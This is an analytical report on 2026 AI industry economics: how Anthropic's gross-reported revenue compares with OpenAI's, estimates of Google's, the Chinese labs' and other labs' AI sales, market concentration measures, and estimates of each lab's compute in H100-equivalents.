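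The 8% for 2025 isn't a reliable estimate of the current share either. Epoch AI combined the $360 million with cloud sales of roughly $1 billion, which implies that the cloud providers kept about 36% of those sales. If they still kept that percentage, with 44% of sales going through clouds, their cut would now be about 16% of Anthropic's total revenue. It could be lower if Anthropic negotiated better terms as it grew, or if cloud sales in 2025 were larger than Epoch AI inferred. A range of 6% to 18% allows for both possibilities.

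### What Anthropic's prospectus settled

Anthropic's prospectus confirmed that the company records cloud marketplace sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Strauss and O'Reilly, whose project campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, point out that the prospectus does not say how much Anthropic pays each cloud provider or earns through each. With those figures, anyone could calculate net revenue by subtraction. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that the SEC could largely fix this lack of disclosure under its existing rules.

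The prospectus includes audited accounts for 2025, so Anthropic's auditors have accepted its treatment of that year's sales. This weakens the suggestion in Dresser's memo that a public company would have to report differently. Auditors still haven't checked the companies' run rates, which Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, was talking about when he told Morningstar that neither company reported on a basis that "would survive a Big Four audit".

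The SEC's decision to let Anthropic's share sale go ahead is not a ruling on gross reporting. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Axios expected the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic to become public and to include the company's reasons for its accounting. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before releasing such letters, and none seem to have appeared by early December. The letters may show which signs of control Anthropic relied on.

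OpenAI's policy will be easier to examine later. The company has filed confidentially for its own share offering and has indicated it will probably list in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Even if the cloud providers' cut of sales were fully disclosed, Anthropic's net revenue could still be misleading. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and also supply its compute, for which Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. A provider could accept a smaller cut of sales in return for a larger or more expensive compute order, which would raise Anthropic's net revenue without leaving it better off.

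### A procedure for comparing the two

1. Use the same period for both companies. Recognised revenue for the same quarter is best. Run rates are acceptable if their dates are close and neither company is growing quickly between them.
2. Find the share of sales that the gross reporter makes through partners.
3. Decide what to subtract. To compare the money each lab receives from sales, subtract only the partner's cut. To see what Anthropic would report under OpenAI's former contract, subtract 80% of cloud sales.
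4. Leave the net reporter's figure alone, unless the comparison is of customers' total spending on each lab's models.
5. Work out how large the adjustment would have to be to reverse the ranking, and ask whether any real contract could produce it.

The table applies this adjustment to the third quarter of 2026 and to the run rates for the end of October, in billions of dollars. All the adjusted figures are estimates, which assume that 44% of Anthropic's sales come through clouds in both periods. OpenAI's October run rate is also an assumption, based on its roughly equal figures for September and November.

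| | Revenue removed | Third-quarter revenue | October run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported | none | 17.0 | 81 |
| Anthropic, using the Axios source's range | 6–10% | 15.3–15.9 | 73–76 |
| Anthropic, if clouds keep 20–40% of their sales | 9–18% | 14.0–15.5 | 67–74 |
| Anthropic, on OpenAI's former Microsoft terms | 35% | 11.0 | 52 |
| Anthropic, direct sales only | 44% | 9.5 | 45 |
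| OpenAI, as reported | none | 10.0 | about 50 |

After subtracting the cloud providers' share, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $14 billion to $16 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. This reduces Anthropic's lead from 70% to between 40% and 60%. Based on October run rates, the adjusted lead is about a third to a half.

The adjustment would have to remove 41% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or 93 cents of every dollar that came through a cloud provider, to bring it down to $10 billion. The same calculation for the run rates gives 87 cents. Neither the reported revenue shares nor OpenAI's former Microsoft contract would remove that much, although applying the contract's terms would make the October comparison nearly a tie.

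The direct-sales row puts OpenAI slightly ahead. It matches OpenAI's present terms with Microsoft, under which OpenAI gets nothing from sales that Microsoft hosts. But Anthropic gets most of the money from its cloud sales, so the row understates its revenue by leaving them out. The row is more useful for showing how much Anthropic depends on other companies to reach its customers.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). That revenue may not last if Anthropic enforces the policy. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. Taking another 7% off the low end of the net estimate would still leave Anthropic with about $12.8 billion for the quarter.

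Anthropic's lead is less secure if we compare what customers spend on each lab's models, which requires adding the sales that OpenAI doesn't record, including Microsoft's. The only available figure is the disputed $70 billion run rate for September. If that was a fair estimate of OpenAI's gross sales, OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic, which had a run rate of $71 billion on the same date. The estimate is also $20 billion a year higher than OpenAI's own figure. On OpenAI's former Microsoft terms, 20% of that difference would add $1 billion a quarter to its revenue, enough to close the gap.

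The $70 billion figure is weak evidence because its origin is uncertain, and Mills first reported it without mentioning any accounting adjustment. Anthropic clearly had more revenue than OpenAI by late 2026, but nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can say with confidence whether customers were also spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's.

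## Adding Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs, and working out market shares

Calculating market shares requires a revenue figure for every large seller, not just Anthropic and OpenAI. The most serious gap is Google, which does not publish Gemini's revenue but may well sell more AI than anyone except those two.

### Gemini in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over seven times Anthropic's. The table uses the breakdown in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Gemini contributes to every line of that breakdown.

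| Part of Alphabet | Revenue | Growth in a year | Where Gemini comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and related advertising | $63.4 billion | 12% | AI answers that may lead people to search more |
| Rest of Google Services | $33.0 billion | about 9% | Paid AI plans, alongside YouTube, phones and other subscriptions |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | Gemini for businesses and developers, alongside storage, databases, security and chips |

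Google Cloud's revenue looks like the closest figure to Google's AI revenue, but its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said the business has 18 product lines that each bring in over $1 billion a year. He also called sales of TPU systems (Google's own AI chips with the equipment and software around them) "a meaningful contributor" to growth, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. AI labs are among the buyers, so some of Google Cloud's revenue is money that other labs spend to compete with Google.

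Google mostly reports Gemini's sales as growth rates. In Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, had 40% more paid monthly users than a quarter earlier, but nobody can convert that into dollars without a starting level. Kurian reported that over twelve months, about 75 customers used at least 10 trillion tokens each, and more than 2,500 others used at least 100 billion each. That adds up to at least 1,000 trillion tokens, worth $1 billion at a hypothetical average price of $1 per million. The real total could be many times higher, because this estimate counts each customer at the minimum and leaves out all the smaller ones.

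Google's subscription figures don't show how much it earns from AI either. It had 350 million paid subscriptions in the first quarter, but YouTube and the storage service Google One were the main drivers. Its AI plans also include file storage, so even subscribers may not know how much of the fee is for Gemini.

Search revenue rose by about $6.8 billion over the year, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was driving the fastest growth in searches for five years. Yet revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quoted an investor who worried that AI is eating into the search business. AI's net effect on Search revenue could be larger than the $6.8 billion increase, or it could be negative.

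### Estimating Gemini's sales from its traffic

Google DeepMind reported revenue of £1.5 billion for 2023. Other parts of Alphabet paid it that money for research, so the figure doesn't measure what customers spent.

Epoch AI instead estimated Gemini's sales for 2023 and 2024 from how much people used it. For subscriptions, it compared Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude on monthly app users, app downloads and visits to each chatbot's website. It assumed that Gemini earned roughly as much per user, download or visit as the other two, and took the geometric mean of the three resulting estimates. For sales to developers, it used visits to the web pages that explain how to connect software to each model.

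Suppose that estimating a lab's subscription revenue from its app users gives $120 million, from its downloads $60 million, and from its website visits $240 million. The geometric mean of these estimates, the cube root of their product, is $120 million. Epoch AI allowed for revenue per user between one-fifth and five times that of the other labs, so the range would be $24 million to $600 million.

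The wide range reflects the uncertainty in the estimate, but it makes the result hard to use. The proxies may also be biased. Many developers of other models copy the format in which software sends requests to OpenAI, so some people who read OpenAI's instructions aren't its customers. Epoch AI's results for Google differed from other public estimates by 48% to 85%, compared with at most 15% for OpenAI and Anthropic, although the other estimates may have measured something broader. The method also excludes Gemini's revenue from Google's own products, which Epoch AI thought might exceed its outside sales.

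Current figures don't make the estimate more precise. Half of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate comes from consumers, or about $21 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Pichai puts the Gemini app at 1 billion users, though that count may not cover the same period as OpenAI's. At the same rate per user, Gemini would earn about $21 billion a year. Allowing for a fivefold error in either direction gives a range of $4 billion to $104 billion. The bottom of that range is the size of ByteDance's AI business, and the top is about what OpenAI and Anthropic earned between them in August.

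### Meta and SpaceX

Meta's accounts for 2025 had one division for its apps and another for headsets and smart glasses, and did not list AI models separately. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Meta offered its chatbot for free, did not sell developers access to its models, and seemed to earn little from licensing deals with cloud providers. Its direct revenue from AI was therefore small, not counting anything AI added to its advertising sales.

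SpaceX's AI revenue is hard to compare with other labs' mainly because it includes rent from Anthropic, which is far larger than xAI's own sales were. Adding SpaceX's AI revenue to Anthropic's counts some dollars twice, since Anthropic pays SpaceX's rent out of what its customers pay. Another difficulty is that xAI also owned the social network X, which sells both advertising and subscriptions that include Grok.

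### Six Chinese companies

The Chinese companies are easier to measure. In their Epoch AI study, Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho estimated that six of them together had about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. 张 gives the figures for each company in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The research firm Rhodium Group had made its own estimates in September, which appear in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The amounts are run rates in billions of dollars.

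| Company | Epoch AI | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Epoch AI's figures add up to $11 billion. Rhodium Group's total was $10.7 billion and included a seventh company, Kuaishou, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Both probably drew on the same company statements and press reports, so their agreement provides less confirmation than independent estimates would. Their estimates for DeepSeek, for which such sources were scarce, differ by a factor of two.

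The study describes five ways these companies earn money from AI: consumer apps, paid access to models, custom systems for businesses and governments, licence fees, and extra sales in their other businesses, such as cloud and advertising.

Chinese consumer apps have large audiences but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of those users paid, a similar share to ChatGPT's. But Chinese prices are lower. Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan, or about $12, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. After the cost of serving users, MiniMax kept 4.7% of its app revenue.

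A company that gives a model away has difficulty selling access to it. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many models through one connection. A day later, twelve other companies were selling it. By mid-September, 26 were, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Use of the model grew 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share of that use fell from 88% to 22%.

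Custom systems earn more per sale. Z.ai, for example, built models for a state-owned company in Hangzhou to help with public transport, flood control and road maintenance. Custom work supplied 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025. But each system needs its own installation and upkeep, so costs grow with sales, and Z.ai let that share fall to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

Cloud companies that host Chinese open-weight models have usually paid the developer nothing, according to the Rhodium Group report that 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) draws on. Moonshot is trying to change this with the licence for Kimi K3, which requires a company that sells access to models and has over $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what the big American clouds earn from the model. A court might not enforce the licence, because US copyright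 law generally protects only human authorship and an automated process produces a model's weights.

The last source of income mostly falls outside the $11 billion, because the ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover paid access to models. ByteDance, for example, earns some of this income from producers of AI-generated short dramas. Producers released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of them made with AI, and then bought advertising on ByteDance's platforms to find an audience. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion of AI-related product revenue for the second quarter, or $7.3 billion annualized. Using that broader figure would raise the six companies' total to about $16 billion, or 15% of OpenAI and Anthropic's, but the comparison would be less like for like.

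### Checking Z.ai and MiniMax against their accounts

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, when both were losing more than $10 for every dollar of revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). As listed companies, they must publish accounts, which auditors check in full once a year. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold from a year earlier to 954 million yuan (about $142 million), and MiniMax's grew almost fourfold to $116.6 million.

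Both amounts are much smaller than the run rates in the table, mostly because of growth. Z.ai's run rate for model access rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. If it grew steadily between those figures, first-half revenue would be roughly $115 million to $145 million, depending on which day of the month each figure describes. Z.ai recorded $123 million from model access, so its run rate looks sound.

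MiniMax's run rate doesn't match its accounts as well. The run rate reportedly grew about fourfold over the same months to more than $800 million, which implies revenue of at least $135 million for the half-year, more than the company recorded. Either sales jumped after June or the run rate includes something the accounts do not. The full-year accounts should show which.

### Two market shares

News reports in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of AI revenue at 89%. The figure comes from The Information's database of 34 AI startups, which have combined run rates of about $80 billion. As Hwang pointed out, the database leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, so 89% cannot be the two leaders' share of all AI sales.

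The total also counts some money twice. Cursor, a coding tool in the database, runs partly on models it buys from the big labs. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it, the total rises by $160.

The trend in the leaders' share may be more informative than its level. Their share rose 4.5 percentage points in six months, while the whole group's revenue grew 112%, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026). These figures imply that the other 32 startups lost share even though their revenue grew by about half.

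Customer spending gives a broader measure of the market. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, expects businesses worldwide to spend $176.8 billion on AI in 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the year should be about $53 billion if sales held at October's level, and OpenAI's about $35 billion. Together that is about $88 billion, or half of Menlo's total.

That calculation is slightly unfair because the $88 billion includes consumer sales and Menlo's figure doesn't. Adding OpenAI's consumer sales and some or all of Anthropic's subscriptions to Menlo's figure brings the market to roughly $200 billion and the two companies' share to 44%. Their August run rate of $105 billion would be just over half of that market, but this compares a recent, higher level of sales with spending for the whole year.

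The two leaders together have either nine-tenths of the market or about half, depending on how the market is defined. Both figures are defensible if the reader knows which definition is used.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every seller's squared percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally between two companies scores 5,000, and one split equally among ten scores 1,000. Because of the squaring, small companies hardly affect the result. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

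In the startup database, Anthropic has about half of revenue and OpenAI has 39%. The squares of these percentages add up to 2,500 + 1,521 = 4,021, and the other 32 companies, which share the remaining 11%, can add at most 121. The table repeats the calculation for other markets.

| Market | Size | Anthropic | OpenAI | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 AI startups, May 2026 | $80 billion | 50% | 39% | 4,000–4,150 |
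| Anthropic, OpenAI and the six Chinese companies, summer 2026 | $116 billion | 56% | 34% | 4,350 |
| The same eight plus Google at $21 billion | $137 billion | 47% | 29% | 3,350 |
| All spending on generative AI, 2026 | about $200 billion | 27% | 18% | at least 1,000 |

Google's figure is missing, but a market of model developers is highly concentrated whatever Gemini earns, unless some other large seller has been left out. As Google's assumed sales rise, the index first falls, then rises again as Google comes to dominate the market. With these nine companies, the index is lowest, at about 3,030, when Google's sales are $50 billion.

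The result for all AI spending is much less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute about 1,000 points to the index. If thousands of small companies share the rest of the market, the index stays near that level, but two more sellers with 20% each would raise it above 1,800.

Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether one company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something outside the market, it is too narrow. A market of only the 34 startups fails this test because a business can replace Claude with Gemini. Total AI spending is too broad because a tool that transcribes meetings can't replace a coding agent. Model developers including Google are the best choice of the four, but even that market may be too broad if customers of coding agents would accept only the two or three strongest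 models.

### Will the concentration last?

A newcomer needs a great deal of money, because a data centre with one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 and listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Its spending was $9.1 billion more than the cash its business produced, even though it had sold $84.8 billion of new shares in June to help pay for AI.

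A lab can rent computing capacity instead of building it, so it can enter the market with less than $38 billion. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to unsettle stock markets in July. These amounts still far exceed what the companies earn. MiniMax spent two and a half times its first-half revenue on research and development. Investors therefore decide which labs can stay in the market, and they could change their minds quickly.

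A drawback of renting chips is that the suppliers are also competitors. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic, resells its models and owns part of the company, while also competing with it. If a bank switches from Gemini to Claude and buys it through Google Cloud, Google loses one sale but gets a share of the revenue from another, more demand for its chips and a slightly more valuable stake in Anthropic. That weakens its reason to undercut Anthropic. But when chips are scarce, Google could supply its own lab first.

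Google has shown little sign of shutting rivals out so far. Kurian said it had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was starting to place the systems in customers' own data centres. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single supplier could easily halt its work. A smaller lab with one supplier would be more vulnerable.

Customers can switch models fairly easily, at least for simple uses. Because so many developers copy OpenAI's request format, changing models can mean editing only a few lines of code. OpenRouter's users quickly left Z.ai for cheaper hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash, which shows that some of them have little loyalty to a host, although they kept the same model. Switching would be harder for a company that has built its software development around Claude, because it would have to test a replacement on its own work, retrain its staff and accept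 some new mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic also each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of their business customers, according to data from Ramp, a spending-management company, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. Customers that large can afford to test alternatives and negotiate prices, so decisions by a few of them could change market shares substantially.

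Cheap open-weight models are taking usage from the leaders much faster than revenue. Chinese models handled 61 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of September 2026, against 22 trillion for American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so it is a poor sample of the market. In Menlo's more representative figures for businesses, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Businesses therefore now pay nearly six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, up from about twice as much.

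If open models were good substitutes for closed ones, that gap should be closing. 张有鱼, a Peking University researcher whom 李 interviewed, thinks the market has split, with OpenAI and Anthropic keeping the hard reasoning tasks and Chinese models doing bulk work such as collecting web pages. The Chinese companies have also been raising prices. Z.ai did so three times in 2026 while its usage kept growing, and Kimi K3 costs over three times as much as its predecessor. Open weights limit what anyone can charge for a model of the same strength and may have prompted some of Anthropic's recent discounts, but so far they have not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from growing.

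The change of leader in 2026 shows that OpenAI's early start and hundreds of millions of users were not enough to keep it in first place. The change is sometimes taken as proof of healthy competition, but two companies can compete hard for first place while the others fall further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of startup revenue was rising in the same months in which Anthropic caught up.

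Competition authorities have mostly looked at the ties between labs and cloud companies. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to computing and give the cloud partners sensitive information about the labs. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. Both inquiries came before Anthropic rose to first place and began renting computing capacity from SpaceX.

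## Measuring and comparing compute

Anthropic runs models on chips that Google owns and rents to it, so both companies could truthfully count those chips as their compute. News reports use "compute" for at least four different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Hardware a company has bought, whoever uses it | Alphabet owned the equivalent of about 5.0 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 |
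| Capacity used | Working hardware available to a lab | OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the same date |
| Capacity promised | Hardware a lab has contracted to use later | Amazon aimed to bring 1 gigawatt of its own chips online for Anthropic during 2026 |
| Training compute | All the calculations that went into one model | About 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated the figures for Alphabet and OpenAI and mentioned Amazon's target. The GPT-6 Astra figure is also an outside estimate, which Our World in Data took from Epoch AI's database of models.

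These quantities can differ widely. OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, while Alphabet owned about three times the capacity that Google DeepMind had. Promised capacity can take years to arrive. By the end of 2025, Meta had reportedly signed contracts to rent chips for $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that it was then paying only about $1 billion a year. Most of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments are also for future infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

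Training compute has a different unit from capacity because it is a total, like the number of loaves a bakery made for one wedding, while capacity is a rate, like the number it can make in an hour. Of the four measures, capacity used is the best for judging what a lab can do now, but labs rarely publish it.

### H100-equivalents

Labs use different chips, so chip counts alone would be misleading. Epoch AI (2026) converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e). It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, then divides by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66, so a lab with 100,000 of each would have about 296,000 H100e.

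A chip's performance in practice depends on its memory and its connections to other chips, as well as its peak speed. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. A lab with newer chips may therefore serve more customers than one with the same H100e total. The estimates also count available chips that a lab leaves idle.

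### From power to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into H100e in four steps.

1. Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on the computing equipment alone. The alternative is that it includes cooling and everything else in the buildings, in which case the equipment's power is 1.1 to 1.7 times lower. After allowing for this, for rounding and for possible error in OpenAI's figure, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts.
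2. Estimate which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions resembled Nvidia's sales, after a delay of roughly six weeks to six months for installation.
3. Find the power per chip. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computing.
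4. Divide the power among the chip types, convert each type into H100e, and add them up.

A simplified calculation comes close to Epoch AI's estimate. If OpenAI had three H100s for every two GB200s, those five chips would draw 8,539 watts and count as 8.06 H100e, or 944 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, probably in part because it includes older, less efficient chips.

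The assumed mix of chips greatly affects the estimate of computing power. The same 1,950 megawatts would support 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. Two labs that each report one gigawatt may therefore have quite different computing power.

### From spending to chips

If a lab's power capacity is unknown, its bill for renting chips can serve instead:

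H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing, neither total gives the annual rate of spending on 31 December 2024. If spending grew smoothly between the two years, that rate would be about $4 billion. Epoch AI thought that growth was probably faster later in 2025, so it lowered the estimate to $3.58 billion.

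Its central price is $1.95 an hour for each H100e, or $17,082 for a year of 8,760 hours. At that annual price, $3.58 billion pays for about 209,000 H100e.

The result is sensitive to the price. At $1.50 an hour, the same money would rent 272,000 H100e, and at $2.50, 163,000. The shortcut of dividing all of 2024's spending by the same yearly price would give only 146,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

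OpenAI can be used to test the spending method, because its spending and power are both known. For the end of 2025, the method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power. Errors of that size are therefore quite possible for labs where spending is the only evidence.

### The five American labs at the end of 2025

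The table gives central estimates in thousands of H100e. The 2025 figures are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the 2024 figures are from the explorer's documentation.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Alphabet's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
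| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

Epoch AI gets the intervals by drawing many random values for each uncertain input, repeating the calculation with each set, and keeping the middle 90% of the results. Its documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which does not change the ranking.

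The intervals support some rankings much better than others. If we treat the errors as independent and the distributions as roughly lognormal, the chances are about as follows:

| Comparison | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind | 60% |
| Anthropic had more than Meta's lab | 70% |
| Google DeepMind had more than Anthropic | 80% |
| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | 90% |
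| Meta's lab had more than SpaceXAI | 95% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each plausibly have had the most compute, but nobody can say with much confidence which lab did. The order of Anthropic and Meta's lab is not much clearer. SpaceXAI was very probably fifth.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, even though the two labs' intervals overlap. This table gives a lower probability. One reason Epoch AI gives in its documentation is that OpenAI's cumulative fundraising was about 50% greater in 2025. The table may also understate the probability that OpenAI was ahead because it treats the errors as independent, while some errors would affect both labs alike. Epoch AI makes this point about companies that own Nvidia chips. For example, one company might own 30% of all Nvidia chips and another 20%, with the total somewhere between 8 million and 16 million.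 The first would then own 2.4 million to 4.8 million and the second 1.6 million to 3.2 million. These ranges overlap, but the first company would own 50% more chips than the second whatever the total.

The compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic can share errors because OpenAI supplied both power figures, and Epoch AI used part of OpenAI's chip mix to convert Anthropic's figure into compute. If that mix was wrong, both estimates would be off in the same direction.

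### Anthropic's small bill and large capacity

Spending and capacity figures seem to conflict on how Anthropic's compute compares with OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9.

Epoch AI lists possible explanations, including late growth in Anthropic's capacity, cheaper chips, less efficient chips and accounting differences. Later figures allow a rough test of the first two.

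The late growth in Anthropic's spending explains little, because OpenAI's spending was rising too. Anthropic was spending about $3 billion a quarter in early 2026, so its yearly rate at the end of 2025 was perhaps $11 billion. The half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) broadly supports the quarterly figure. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, and smooth growth from $16.3 billion would put its yearly rate at the turn of the year near $28 billion. Anthropic's rate was still only about 40% of that.

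Cheaper chips could explain more. Anthropic must have been paying about $1.05 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.85 if Epoch AI's capacity estimates are right. Anthropic rents many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which generally cost less than Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 with similar specifications. But Anthropic would need to have received nearly that whole discount across its fleet, and the companies renting it the chips also want a profit.

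OpenAI might have misjudged Anthropic's capacity, but its incentives make the puzzle harder to solve. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI was promoting its lead in compute to investors. That would have tempted it to understate Anthropic's capacity, yet the small bill suggests that 1.4 gigawatts was too high.

The data centres provide a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

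At the market prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour that SemiAnalysis found in 2025, Anthropic's $11 billion would have rented about 800,000 to 970,000 H100e. A total of around 1 million would therefore be roughly consistent with the spending, the buildings and the memo. It is a little below Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.19 million but well within its interval.

### Models on other companies' clouds

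The comparison also depends on whether chips that run a lab's models for a cloud provider's customers count as the lab's or the provider's. Epoch AI assigns them to whoever pays, so it includes them in Anthropic's total, where they made up roughly 10%, and excludes them from OpenAI's.

Counting them for both labs might raise OpenAI's capacity to as much as 2.18 million H100e, or 1.8 times Anthropic's instead of 1.5 times. Leaving them out for both would also widen OpenAI's lead, to 1.6 times, by lowering Anthropic's capacity to about 1.07 million H100e.

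A comparison of how much the world uses each lab's models should include the chips that cloud providers use to run those models for their customers. These chips should be left out of a comparison of research capacity, because a lab may be unable to reassign them to its researchers.

These amounts are even rougher than most figures on this subject. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought that including cloud-hosted models would add about 25% to each lab's total, and possibly up to 50% for OpenAI. By September, it had lowered its high estimate for OpenAI to 25% and was treating Anthropic's total as already including cloud-hosted models.

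### Google's and Meta's own chips

Google DeepMind's compute has to be estimated as a share of Alphabet's total, which is fairly well known. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the 4.98 million H100e Alphabet owned at the end of 2025 was installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's AI compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including running Gemini for customers, took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That is 46% of the running compute, or about 1.58 million H100e.

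DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI if its share was above 51%. Epoch AI considers any share from about a third to two-thirds plausible, so a small change in the assumed share can change which lab ranks higher.

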